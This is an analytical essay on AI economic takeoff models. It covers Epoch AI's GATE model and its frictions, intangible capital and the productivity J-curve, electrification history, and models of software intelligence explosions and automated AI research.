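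Benzell and Fradkin both put the chance of growth above 20 percent in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper hardly changed their minds. Benzell supposed that a quarter of all work could be automated without new physical equipment. He reasoned that AI would have to take over that entire quarter by 2027 for growth to exceed 20 percent, because two years is too short to build robots for the rest or to reinvest the extra income. He could imagine an intelligence explosion within a few years, but not one that raised measured output that quickly.

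In its guide to the online version, Epoch AI says these conditional forecasts are not its own predictions. It describes the numbers as "substantially more uncertain and unreliable" than the general patterns, and warns that some results may be errors by the program that searches for the planner's best choices. The podcast's summary nevertheless led with the 23 percent figure.

### The three add-ons

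The first add-on represents research spillovers. When a company discovers a better algorithm, its competitors also benefit, so the company earns only part of the discovery's value and spends less on research than would be best for everyone. Epoch AI models this with the R&D wedge, a parameter that makes the planner underestimate what research achieves. Potlogea and Ho set the wedge to 10, slightly above its default of 8. In the paper's version, the planner makes one plan for the whole simulation and sticks to it even when research works better than expected. The documentation describes a harsher version, in which research actually becomes less productive.

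The wedge barely changes the planner's AI investment in 2025. It applies only to research, not to buying chips. It may not slow research much either, because efficiency in the model grows at a rate proportional to research spending raised to the power 0.14. At a given level of technology, spending a tenth as much slows progress by only 28 percent.

The second add-on makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. Potlogea and Ho gave a 50 percent chance that AI would never automate more than 30 percent of tasks and a 50 percent chance that it would eventually automate them all. When the model includes both this uncertainty and the wedge, AI investment in 2025 falls from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent, or roughly $16 trillion.

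But the pessimistic half of this belief is always wrong, because Epoch AI wanted to study the transition to full automation and so had AI eventually become able to do all tasks in every simulation. As soon as AI can do more than 30 percent of tasks, the planner knows that the limit doesn't exist and invests accordingly. The add-on therefore represents investors who hesitate unnecessarily, but not a world in which their doubts are justified.

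The third add-on prevents workers from changing tasks. Suppose AI provides unlimited labour for a third of all tasks. With rho at −0.65, the economy's combined labour input becomes 2.8 times as large if the displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks, and 1.9 times as large if none of them do. Some displaced workers would find other work in practice, so the add-on makes the most pessimistic possible assumption about reallocation.

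With all three add-ons switched on, growth is 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho compare this to the fastest growth East Asian economies achieved in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

This is because two of the three frictions fade as automation advances. The planner's doubts end at 30 percent automation. Workers' inability to change tasks matters less as fewer tasks depend on people, and stops being a bottleneck when AI can do everything. The wedge persists, but it slows only research, and the planner can still buy more chips. A shortage of land or natural resources would still limit growth after full automation, but Epoch AI leaves this setting off.

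These results also provide little evidence about takeoff duration, because Potlogea and Ho compare growth rates at given shares of automated tasks. A friction could delay 40 percent automation by several years without changing the growth rate at that point.

### Adding frictions until the answer looks right

Potlogea and Ho worried that adding more bottlenecks until growth looked normal would force the model to produce the result they wanted, so they made the three add-ons optional and left them out of the default version.

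Suppose a modeller is sure that world growth cannot exceed 5 percent and adds frictions until the model's forecast falls to that level. A colleague who would accept 15 percent stops adding them when the forecast reaches 15 percent. All the frictions might be real, but each forecast reflects what the modeller believed beforehand. They could avoid this by choosing the frictions and their sizes from evidence before seeing the results.

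Epoch AI didn't entirely avoid the problem, because the version with add-ons is not a balanced correction of the default version. Epoch AI looked for frictions because the results seemed too high, so all three add-ons slow the model down. It left out AI's effect on other research because including it would produce infinite growth with many settings, which the program could not easily handle. The size of the wedge is also a guess, and Epoch AI lists it among the model's highly uncertain inputs.

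The finding that growth still becomes explosive is more convincing because Epoch AI was trying to bring growth down. But it applies only to the frictions Epoch AI tried, which did not include slow adoption, a shortage of robots or the intangible capital that firms have to build before they benefit from new technology.

### Criticism from both directions

Benzell and Fradkin tried to make the model produce a future without a takeoff. Benzell chose the most pessimistic settings the website allowed, including a training requirement of 10^41 operations for full automation, and still got 10 percent growth in 2030. When Fradkin changed the size of the gap over which automation happens, the enormous growth moved from 2027 to 2028. He found this suspicious because there is little evidence about the gap.

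Greenblatt had the opposite difficulty of making the model fast enough. He noted that it doesn't separate out the computation developers use for experiments, which he believes is more than they use for training or useful work.

Potlogea and Ho mention the criticism from both directions as one reason to take the results seriously. This is weak support, because the two sides criticise different parts of the forecast and could both be right.

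Benzell and Fradkin also suggested that GATE might be too slow because AI in the model doesn't make existing machines more efficient, for instance by improving how a factory heats its buildings. They also discussed a friction that the model leaves out, which is that competing companies repeat much of the same training. To account for this, Benzell would divide the total training computation by five, for the five leading laboratories. That is a reduction of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or about 10 percentage points of tasks automated in the model, and he thought it might delay progress by only a year.

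The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, recommended publishing it. He praised its attention to bottlenecks, which he thinks many technology leaders ignore. His main criticism was that rho never changes. An AI system that does routine tasks makes an experienced professional more productive, but a better system might later supervise that professional or take over the job. Golub thinks many of the model's qualitative predictions could be fragile if rho changed over time or differed widely across the economy. This criticism is serious because Epoch AI asks readers to trust the qualitative predictions more than the numbers.

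### Too little investment or a wrong model?

Epoch AI started the model with $200 billion a year of spending on chips and data centres, based on what the major AI companies spent in 2024. Spending has since grown quickly. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*).

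| | GATE, default | GATE, with the wedge and investor uncertainty | Four largest American spenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment in 2025 | $25 trillion | About $16 trillion | $410 billion |
| Multiple of the four companies' spending | 61 | About 40 | 1 |

The comparison is rough because the four companies' spending includes warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, and leaves out spending by other companies and countries. But correcting for this could not plausibly close a fortyfold gap. If the four companies' spending kept growing at the 77 percent rate planned for 2026, it would take about six more years to reach $25 trillion.

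Potlogea and Ho see the gap as at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they would weigh this against the harm AI might do. They suggest that investors may hold back because they expect regulation or high taxes on their profits, don't know what it will cost to automate physical work, or find it hard to believe that the future will be very different. Potlogea and Ho also accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see, and they don't claim to know the main cause.

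The spillovers don't explain much of the gap, since the wedge barely changed investment in 2025. Golub doubts that companies do too little AI research. Companies don't bear the risks that AI creates for everyone else, and competition for a dominant position could lead them to spend too much. If so, investment might be above what is best for society even though it is far below GATE's figure.

Most of the gap more likely comes from errors in the model. GATE lets the planner move about a quarter of world output into AI within a year if it pays the extra cost. Epoch AI's evidence on factories comes from ordinary expansion, and nobody has observed what happens when spending on chips rises a hundredfold. The factories may not be ready in time at any price. Investors also lack the planner's knowledge of the future.

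The gap also affects the growth forecast, which depends partly on the planner's enormous investment. The world did not invest $25 trillion in 2025, so the 23 percent forecast for 2027 assumes investment that did not happen. If growth in 2027 is close to 3 percent, that will not show whether GATE is right about what AI can automate with a given amount of computation.

Updating the starting year wouldn't solve this, because the planner would again choose far more investment than anyone is making. Benzell had suggested to one of the modellers that users should set the savings rate themselves. With a similar setting for AI investment, Epoch AI could enter the amounts that companies actually spent and compare the model's growth and automation with what happened.

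## Intangible capital and reorganisation as a brake on growth

A firm that buys an AI system usually has to change how it works before the system pays off. It retrains staff, tidies up its records, rewrites procedures and reassigns responsibilities. Economists call the results intangible capital, meaning skills, processes and redesigned organisations that mostly don't appear in company accounts. Building this capital takes time and money, which GATE and the Full Takeoff Model leave out. This is the best documented of the frictions the modellers omit, because economists have studied how firms adjusted to electric motors and computers.

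### The productivity J-curve

In the productivity J-curve, measured productivity first lags and later overshoots while firms build intangible capital around a new technology. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models why this happens with general-purpose technologies, which have uses across most of the economy.

If a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of goods a year, and it assigns ten of them to redesign the business around AI, its recorded output falls from $10 million to $9 million. The number of employees is the same, so recorded productivity also falls by 10 percent. But if the new design is worth the $1 million it cost, the firm is as productive as before. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson (2026) points out that standard accounting would have counted the ten employees' work as output if they had put up an office building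 instead.

The second error comes after the redesign is finished. Suppose all 100 employees make goods again and now produce $11 million worth. Recorded productivity jumps by 22 percent. Some of that jump only reverses the earlier dip, and some is a return on the $1 million asset, which the statistics never counted as an input.

Growth accounting, the standard way of splitting output growth into its sources, gives a simple correction for total factor productivity (TFP):

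true TFP growth ≈ recorded TFP growth + n·g_N − u·g_U

Here n is the value of new intangible assets as a share of output, and g_N is the growth rate of that value. Existing intangible assets earn a share u of output, and their stock grows at rate g_U. The first correction adds the missing output, and the second subtracts the missing input. The table applies the formula to invented numbers.

| | Early years | Later years |
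|---|---|---|
| New intangible assets | 4 percent of output, growing 30 percent a year | 5 percent of output, shrinking 4 percent a year |
| Existing intangible assets | Earn 2.5 percent of output, stock growing 20 percent a year | Earn 6 percent of output, stock growing 5 percent a year |
| Correction for missing output | +1.2 points | −0.2 points |
| Correction for missing input | −0.5 points | −0.3 points |
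| Recorded TFP growth | 1.3 percent | 2.5 percent |
| True TFP growth | 2.0 percent | 2.0 percent |

The errors are large only while firms are rapidly changing how much they invest in reorganising. If they spend a steady share of output on it, the two corrections nearly cancel.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their own version of the correction to American data. After allowing for the intangible assets that go with computer hardware and software, they estimated that TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official figure, or about 0.6 percentage points a year if spread over 25 years. They inferred the size of the missing assets from what investors pay for firms that own a lot of hardware and software, so the estimate depends on how accurately share prices reflect the value of those assets.

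### Electric motors in American factories

The economic historian Paul David made electrification the standard example of slow adjustment. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) compared computers, which by then had done little for recorded productivity, with dynamos, the generators that produced electric power.

Electric motors first drove factory machinery in about 1884, going by the dates in Devine (1983). Around 1900, steam engines still provided about 80 percent of the power for driving machinery, and David puts the share of electric motors in 1899 at under 5 percent. That share passed 50 percent around 1919 and reached nearly 80 percent in 1929.

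The gain in productivity came in the last of those decades. David and Wright (2003) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

Motors spread at much the same pace before and after 1919, gaining between 2 and 3 percentage points a year, but manufacturers changed how they used them. In the older arrangement, called group drive, a motor turned a shaft that powered a group of machines, and owners often just added motors to their existing equipment. In the 1920s many firms built new plants with unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, the buildings could be lighter and have a single storey. Managers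 could arrange machines in the order materials passed through them and alter one department without shutting down the whole plant.

Manufacturers had waited partly because their old factories still worked, so replacing them was not profitable. Electricity also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914 to 1917, when large central power stations took over from small generators in individual plants.

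The surge had causes besides reorganisation. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress then restricted it. After 1920, industrial wages, adjusted for inflation, were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers raised their hiring standards and fewer workers left their jobs. David and Wright attribute the boom to these changes combined with electrification and high investment, so the size of the boom is an upper estimate of what new factory layouts achieved.

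### Evidence from firms that use AI

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for a J-curve in American factories. They worked with the U.S. Census Bureau to collect data on industrial AI for 2017 and 2021, and compared how plants performed after adopting it. Productivity and profits fell at first, but plants that had adopted AI early saw gains in the medium term.

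The factory study attributes the fall in productivity to costly adjustment, "not just mismeasurement". In the example of the 100 employees, the firm lost nothing when recorded productivity fell, but the factories did. Unfinished goods piled up between production steps, and the plants produced less efficiently while they were buying robots and cutting staff. Some of the dip in a J-curve can therefore be a real brake on growth.

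Older businesses had the largest losses. In the Census Bureau's edition of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, about a third of the losses at older plants came from abandoning structured production management. Kristina McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play" and that the changes it requires cause friction, particularly for established firms.

The recovery is less certain than the loss because it was measured in plants that survived the initial dip. If ten equal plants adopt AI, two close and the other eight grow by 10 percent, the survivors look successful, but 12 percent of the original output is lost unless competitors or the survivors replace it. The data also end in 2021, before firms had chatbots or AI agents. They show how factories absorbed tools for particular jobs and are weaker evidence about a system that could do most cognitive work.

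Adoption figures depend heavily on what the survey counts. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, found that 22.8 percent of some 28,500 manufacturing plants reported any use of AI as of 2021, but the figure was far lower once they weighted it by how intensively each plant used AI. In the Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses across the economy, the share of firms reporting AI use on the current question recently rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. At that pace, AI use would take nearly five more years to reach half of all firms, and a firm can answer yes without having reorganised anything.

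Large companies are further along. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 percent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. This fits the J-curve, in which costs come before returns, and it also fits the simpler theory that agents aren't yet worth much to most firms. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

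Software development shows in more detail where the gains stall. In September 2026, MIT Sloan described a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match.

Suppose coding takes 36 percent of the time that goes into a release. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and the rest of the work takes as long as before, a team finishes releases about 1.3 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the team would finish releases only 1.56 times as fast, because people would still have to review and test the code and decide what to build. Teams might remove this bottleneck by reorganising, in which case releases would catch up with coding after a delay. If they can't, releases will lag behind coding until AI can do the remaining work too.

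Syverson finds that output per hour across the American economy has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5 percent in the 2010s. AI was probably not the only original cause, because the acceleration began when AI investment was still small. In his comparison of sectors, those that had adopted AI more widely by 2025 tended to have a larger increase in their contribution to productivity growth, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, with a large acceleration and little AI use. Excluding it more than doubles the correlation, though Syverson warns that dropping a sector because it doesn't fit is statistically risky.

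### Does adjustment always take decades?

Electrification suggests that reorganisation does slow growth. About 35 years passed between the first factory motors and the productivity surge, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course. Syverson reports that for other technologies, productivity could be understated for well over a decade.

But much of the delay in electrification came from waiting for cheap power and for old buildings to wear out. Once power became cheap and firms were building new plants, the productivity surge followed within a few years. AI runs mostly on computers and networks that firms already have, and the large AI developers and cloud companies pay for most of the new data centres. Some firms have an equivalent of the old factory, such as an ageing records system that works too well to be worth replacing.

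Syverson's figure is also weaker evidence of delay than it seems. A long period of understated productivity means that firms kept increasing their investment in intangible assets. They did not necessarily have to wait that long for benefits, because the first projects may have produced benefits while spending on later ones was still growing. On this account, true productivity was higher than the official figures throughout.

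The history supports a lag of at least several years for established firms better than it supports a fixed lag of decades. According to Syverson, past general-purpose technologies raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. Even in the boom after factories had adjusted to electricity, manufacturing productivity grew far more slowly than the 20 or 30 percent growth rates in takeoff models. Those forecasts depend on AI replacing nearly all human labour, which electric motors did not do, so electricity is a better guide to the early part of a takeoff than to the end.

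### Can AI do the reorganising?

Those who expect the lag to shrink argue that reorganising is mostly cognitive work, such as mapping the existing process, designing a new one, transferring the data, writing the software and training the staff. An AI that can do all cognitive tasks can do these too, and cheap AI labour would make intangible capital cheap to produce.

The argument is right about that part of the work, but other parts take a set amount of time or need other people's consent. Suppose a reorganisation takes 24 months, with 15 spent on analysis, software and training materials, and nine on negotiating with staff, getting a regulator's approval and running the new process alongside the old one. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the whole project takes 10.5 months. Faster AI alone cannot cut it below nine. Organisations could shorten those nine months if they trusted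 AI enough to skip running the two processes side by side, but they would first have to learn to trust it.

Current evidence for the claim is mixed. AI has sped up coding a great deal, but the work around it has not kept pace, and large firms' profits do not yet show that agents are working out how to use agents. These results come from systems that still need a person for much of the remaining work, so they do not settle what would happen with an AI that could also test the product and redesign the team.

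New firms are another way around the lag, because a company that starts out with AI doing most of the work has no old procedures to replace. The gains of the 1920s came largely with newly built plants, and in McElheran's data the losses fell mainly on older businesses. New firms still have to find customers and funding, and in medicine or banking they need licences, so entry is probably quickest in fields such as software.

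If the lag shrinks as AI improves, the effects of early and later systems could reach the economy close together, so slow adjustment today is weak evidence that later effects will also be gradual.

### Judging a model by GDP data

A forecast can be right about actual growth but wrong about recorded growth, because the statistics leave out intangible assets. GDP leaves out the production of these assets, so recorded GDP growth is too low for as long as spending on them grows faster than the rest of the economy. Productivity figures also leave out the use of these assets as an input, which makes the figures too high later.

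If recorded GDP growth were 3 percent, true growth would be about 4 percent with the early-year numbers from the table. A model that correctly predicted 4 percent would look wrong. Errors of this size matter for modest forecasts such as Acemoglu's, whose entire predicted gain is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

If explosive growth, such as the 23 percent that GATE projects for 2027, does not appear in the statistics, unrecorded intangible investment will not be the reason. Suppose true output started at 100 and grew by 20 percent a year for two years, while recorded output grew by 3 percent a year. True output would reach 144 and recorded output about 106, so more than a quarter of true output would have to be unrecorded training, redesign and similar work. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found for computers was 15.9 percent, and it built up over decades.

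The J-curve can also be used to excuse a failed forecast. Syverson rightly says that if measured productivity growth stayed slow despite wide adoption, this would not show that AI was having no effect. But slow growth would not be evidence of an effect either. Someone who uses the J-curve to explain a failed forecast should point to signs of the hidden investment, such as the hours staff spend redesigning processes, or share prices that have risen much faster than the value of firms' recorded assets.

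The later phase can mislead in the other direction. In the table, recorded productivity growth nearly doubles, from 1.3 to 2.5 percent, while the true rate stays at 2 percent. An observer who took that rise for the start of a takeoff would be mistaking a change in measurement error for faster growth.

Mismeasurement can also change the recorded length of an impact takeoff. One of Davidson's measures runs from 5 percent to 20 percent output growth. Suppose true growth rises by one percentage point a year around the first milestone and by ten points a year around the second, and the statistics understate it by one point throughout. They would then show the first milestone a year late and the second only about five weeks late, so the recorded takeoff would be almost eleven months shorter than the real one.

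## How strongly frictions bind inside AI research

In many takeoff models, progress speeds up because AI does AI research, which a company can arrange with its own staff and computers. Hospitals, insurers and factories could therefore take decades to reorganise without slowing a takeoff inside a handful of AI companies. Davidson expects AI companies to adopt their own systems quickly, since they face few rules and have no outside customers to win over.

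Laboratories still have frictions of their own. Experiments use up computing power, new systems take months to train, and people check much of the work.

### A model of software progress on fixed chips

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, published two reports on software intelligence explosions in 2025. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Davidson examined whether AI could start one on a fixed stock of chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden then estimated how fast such an explosion would be.

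Their simulation starts when a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This gives it 900 times as much research labour. Software, S, then improves according to

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β), where R = L^α · C^(1−α)

R is the research input, which combines labour L with C, the computing power for experiments, and a sets the starting speed. The exponents λ (for duplicated work) and β (for ideas getting harder to find) are those in Jones's equation. Labour grows in step with software because AI does all the research, while C stays fixed. Software counts as doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI.

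Each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before. With the median values (β = 0.25, λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5), each doubling takes about 3 percent less time than the last. The return to research, r = λα/β, is 1.2 at these values, and progress speeds up only while r is above 1.

Davidson and Houlden drew the inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
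| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Return to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour, λα | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up already allows for a lot of friction, because 900 times the labour makes progress only eight times as fast. Surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model suggested speed-ups of between 10 and 28 times, and Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median to be cautious.

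The return of 1.2 comes from several adjustments to an estimate of 1.4 based on computer vision data. Including gains in capability and improvements made after training raises the estimate to about 4. It then falls to 3 because the stock of chips for experiments stops growing, and to 1.7 because researchers can no longer find easy improvements at each new scale of hardware. The last reduction, to 1.2, allows for returns getting worse by 2030. Several of these adjustments are guesses, and together they bring the median close to the threshold of 1.

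Converting capability into numbers of copies is one of the weaker steps. Tadepalli objects that, under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led work on the first GPT models. If no number of weak researchers can match a great one, running more copies is a poor substitute for making each copy more capable.

The most uncertain input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 operations to train, compared with an estimated 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning. They guess that the best possible software would be four to ten orders of magnitude more efficient than human learning. In the simulation, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches that limit. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 about a sixth of the way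 there, and progress slows from then on.

### How the result depends on friction

The table shows the chance that better software alone brings a given number of years of AI progress within a short period. Davidson and Houlden measure those years at the recent pace, which came from improvements in both software and computing power.

| Progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
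| At least 3 years | 57 percent | 41 percent |
| At least 10 years | 18 percent | 12 percent |

They put "~60%" on the first outcome and say that they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

The one-year figures come mostly from the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently provided half of AI progress, so three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. If the initial speed-up stayed constant, the chance of this would be 60 percent, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year would be 17 percent. Those are nearly the published results, so runs that accelerate and runs that slow down must roughly offset each other over a year. They don't over four months, when a constant speed-up would give only a 21 percent chance of three years of progress, about half the published figure.

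The same table shows the effect of a constant friction. In this model, halving the initial speed makes everything take twice as long. If a friction slowed all of the research to a third of its speed, whatever took four months would take a year, and the chance of three years' progress within one year would still be 41 percent, down from 57 percent.

A delay that stays the same length while research speeds up is more serious, because it rules out infinite growth and takes up a growing share of each cycle. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up means a doubling about every 11 days. At that pace, about eight doublings would fit within a three-month training run.

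In one version of the model, developers use some of their software gains to shorten training. Each time research doubles in speed, training has to take half as long, which uses up one extra doubling of software. Research then needs about six software doublings, instead of five, to double its speed, and the chance of three years' progress in one year barely changes. But this version assumes that developers can keep shortening training runs, so it does not cover a safety test or human review that always takes a month.

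The main simulation excludes human delays, so the company never pauses for people to understand what is happening, check that the AI is safe or assess legal risks. OpenAI, in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, each reported pausing some training in 2026, and none of these models includes such a delay.

Assuming fixed computing power, in contrast, understates speed, because companies would probably keep buying chips. The 60 percent is therefore a conditional forecast rather than an upper bound on speed, even for AI research alone.

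### Does computing power for experiments limit progress?

Suppose a company has 900 times as many researchers but no more chips. Each researcher then has one nine-hundredth as much computing power for testing ideas, and people disagree about how much that matters.

Davidson and Houlden's equation sets rho, the parameter for substitution between labour and computing power, to 0, so more labour always helps, though less and less. With rho below zero, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing unless computing power also grows. The table uses other values of rho, keeping λ at 0.6 and giving labour and computing power equal weight.

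| rho | Speed-up from 900 times the labour | Speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15 times | No limit |
| 0 (Davidson and Houlden) | 8 times | No limit |
| −0.2 | 4 times | 8 times |
| −0.5 | 2.2 times | 2.3 times |
| −1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |

A modest change in rho can remove most of the explosion. Davidson's best guess for tasks across the whole economy is −0.5, and using that value for AI research would put the speed-up near the bottom of the range he and Houlden allow. The feedback loop would also fade, because better software would supply more labour that the company could not use.

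Companies use a lot of computing power for experiments. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that only 10 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to training that did not directly produce a released system. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion could improve algorithms by more than one order of magnitude.

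Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a system of a given quality, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden add that the most useful experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Companies haven't been able to run more of these as they added chips, because the biggest runs grew too, but software has still improved quickly.

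This reply depends on new methods working at the scale a company can afford. Hans Gundlach and his colleagues found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only if there is enough computing power to exploit it, so progress would stop if the supply of chips were fixed. They also suggest that the gap may exist because researchers expected to have more chips every year and so looked for methods that suit large runs. AI researchers with a fixed supply might look for different methods.

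There is little direct evidence on rho. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips, but their results were inconclusive. AI researchers interviewed for the *AI 2027* scenario thought that having a tenth of the computing power would make them 40 percent slower. That suggests they could work around a shortage, but none of them has experienced a 900-fold one.

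### Loops that run through the economy

Keeping chips fixed leaves out two feedback loops, in which AI could speed up its own progress by designing better chips or by producing more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production.

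Loops that are more likely to keep progress accelerating are also more exposed to outside frictions. A company can improve software on its own, but producing more chips requires factories, power stations and building permits, so regulators and neighbours can slow that loop most easily. Cunningham and colleagues report that *The Economist* counted at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

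In the working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine both kinds of loop. In their model, research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning it keeps accelerating, if the combined loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 percent of work in other sectors leads to a singularity, or infinite output, within six years.

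The six years concern a world where AI already does all software research, and they end at a mathematical infinity. They are therefore not a takeoff duration as Davidson defined it in 2023, which ends when AI can do the last cognitive task. Although 5 percent is a modest share, slow adoption would also delay the money that the economic loop spends on research.

The abstract says that bottlenecks "do not overturn the result if task automation advances sufficiently fast". Davidson's older formula for partial automation shows why speed matters. With rho at −0.5, the ceiling on output rises eightfold in a year if the share of tasks left to people halves, by about 37 percent if the share shrinks by a tenth, and not at all if it stays the same. For growth to keep accelerating under this formula, the share has to shrink faster and faster. With bottlenecks, the result therefore depends on how quickly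 AI takes over the last tasks, which are presumably the hardest.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the software loop with recent data. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or training chips. It occurs in their model if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- The return to research, which they put at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year.
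- The gain in AI capability from better algorithms, which they put at 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, for each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency.
- The extra research effort that comes with each additional point on that index, which nobody has measured well.

The third number would have to be at least 0.15, meaning that each new point of capability makes AI research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported working about four times as fast with Claude, which works out to about 9 percent per point. Gains of 15 percent per point would have made them more than nine times as fast.

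On these figures the loop is not yet self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speed-up is very likely too high, and it covers only engineers' work, while research also depends on chips. But the threshold is also uncertain. They cite an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithms improve tenfold a year across all of training. If research effort still triples each year, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, and 9 percent would exceed it. Their average also wouldn't show any recent increase, and they expect newer systems to help more per point than older ones did.

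Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, that they "cannot rule out" an extended and rapid acceleration. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), improvements can start to amplify one another before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be fast for other reasons, such as more chips. To tell whether improvements are amplifying one another, researchers would need to measure more than the speed of progress, including the length of a development cycle.

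### What the laboratories have measured

Most figures on automated research come from the companies that build the systems. The table includes one survey by METR for comparison.

| Who measured it | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, by asking its staff | Speed-up from using Claude | About 4 times |
| METR, by asking technical workers | Speed-up from using AI | 1.4 to 2 times |
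| Anthropic, from its own records | Code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic, by comparing Claude with researchers | How often Claude made the better research decision | 64 percent in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025 |
| OpenAI, from its own records | Share of research computing power that goes on running AI to write code | Grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |

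These figures show that AI companies adopt AI much faster than most firms do, as Davidson expected, but not that research has sped up by the same factors. Writing code is one step in the work, and the 100-fold rise measures only what OpenAI put in. If research effort is growing that fast and algorithms are improving no faster than before, the return to research is lower than Cunningham and colleagues assumed.

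In September 2026, Anthropic reported in a post on the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work, and Help Net Security's report on the announcement said they had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

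Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins only when AI research no longer needs human help. Until then, people's time limits the pace of research, just as human review and testing slow software releases when AI speeds up the coding.

METR researchers tested AI agents on a real research problem, speeding up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT, and compared the cost with that of human contributors. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The result comes from a single run on one problem, and later systems may do better. But it suggests that companies can't yet make steady progress by spending more on AI labour, which the software models assume they will eventually be able to do.

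### An acceleration that stays narrow

AI may speed up only some parts of AI research. Suppose training a system takes two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step needed no computing power at all, training would be only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI could improve the other step too. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where results are easy to check, such as making existing software run faster, and smaller gains in inventing new designs.

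They apply the same reasoning to what AI learns to do. Better algorithms might bring rapid gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, without similar gains in work that depends on scarce data or on judgements that take months to verify. AI research could then speed itself up while AI remained unable to do a large share of other cognitive work. Takeoff by Davidson's definition would be incomplete, and the rest would depend on how quickly companies could gather data from the outside world, where the slower frictions apply. However, a system built to improve algorithms might discover how to learn new tasks from very few examples, and the acceleration would then soon spread to other work.

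## How idealised forecasts of technology have turned out

Researchers have checked forecasts of several older technologies, and more recently of AI, and found that some were too fast and others too slow. If forecasts that ignore frictions were always too fast, we could lengthen a takeoff model's durations without knowing which frictions matter for AI.

### Five older forecasts

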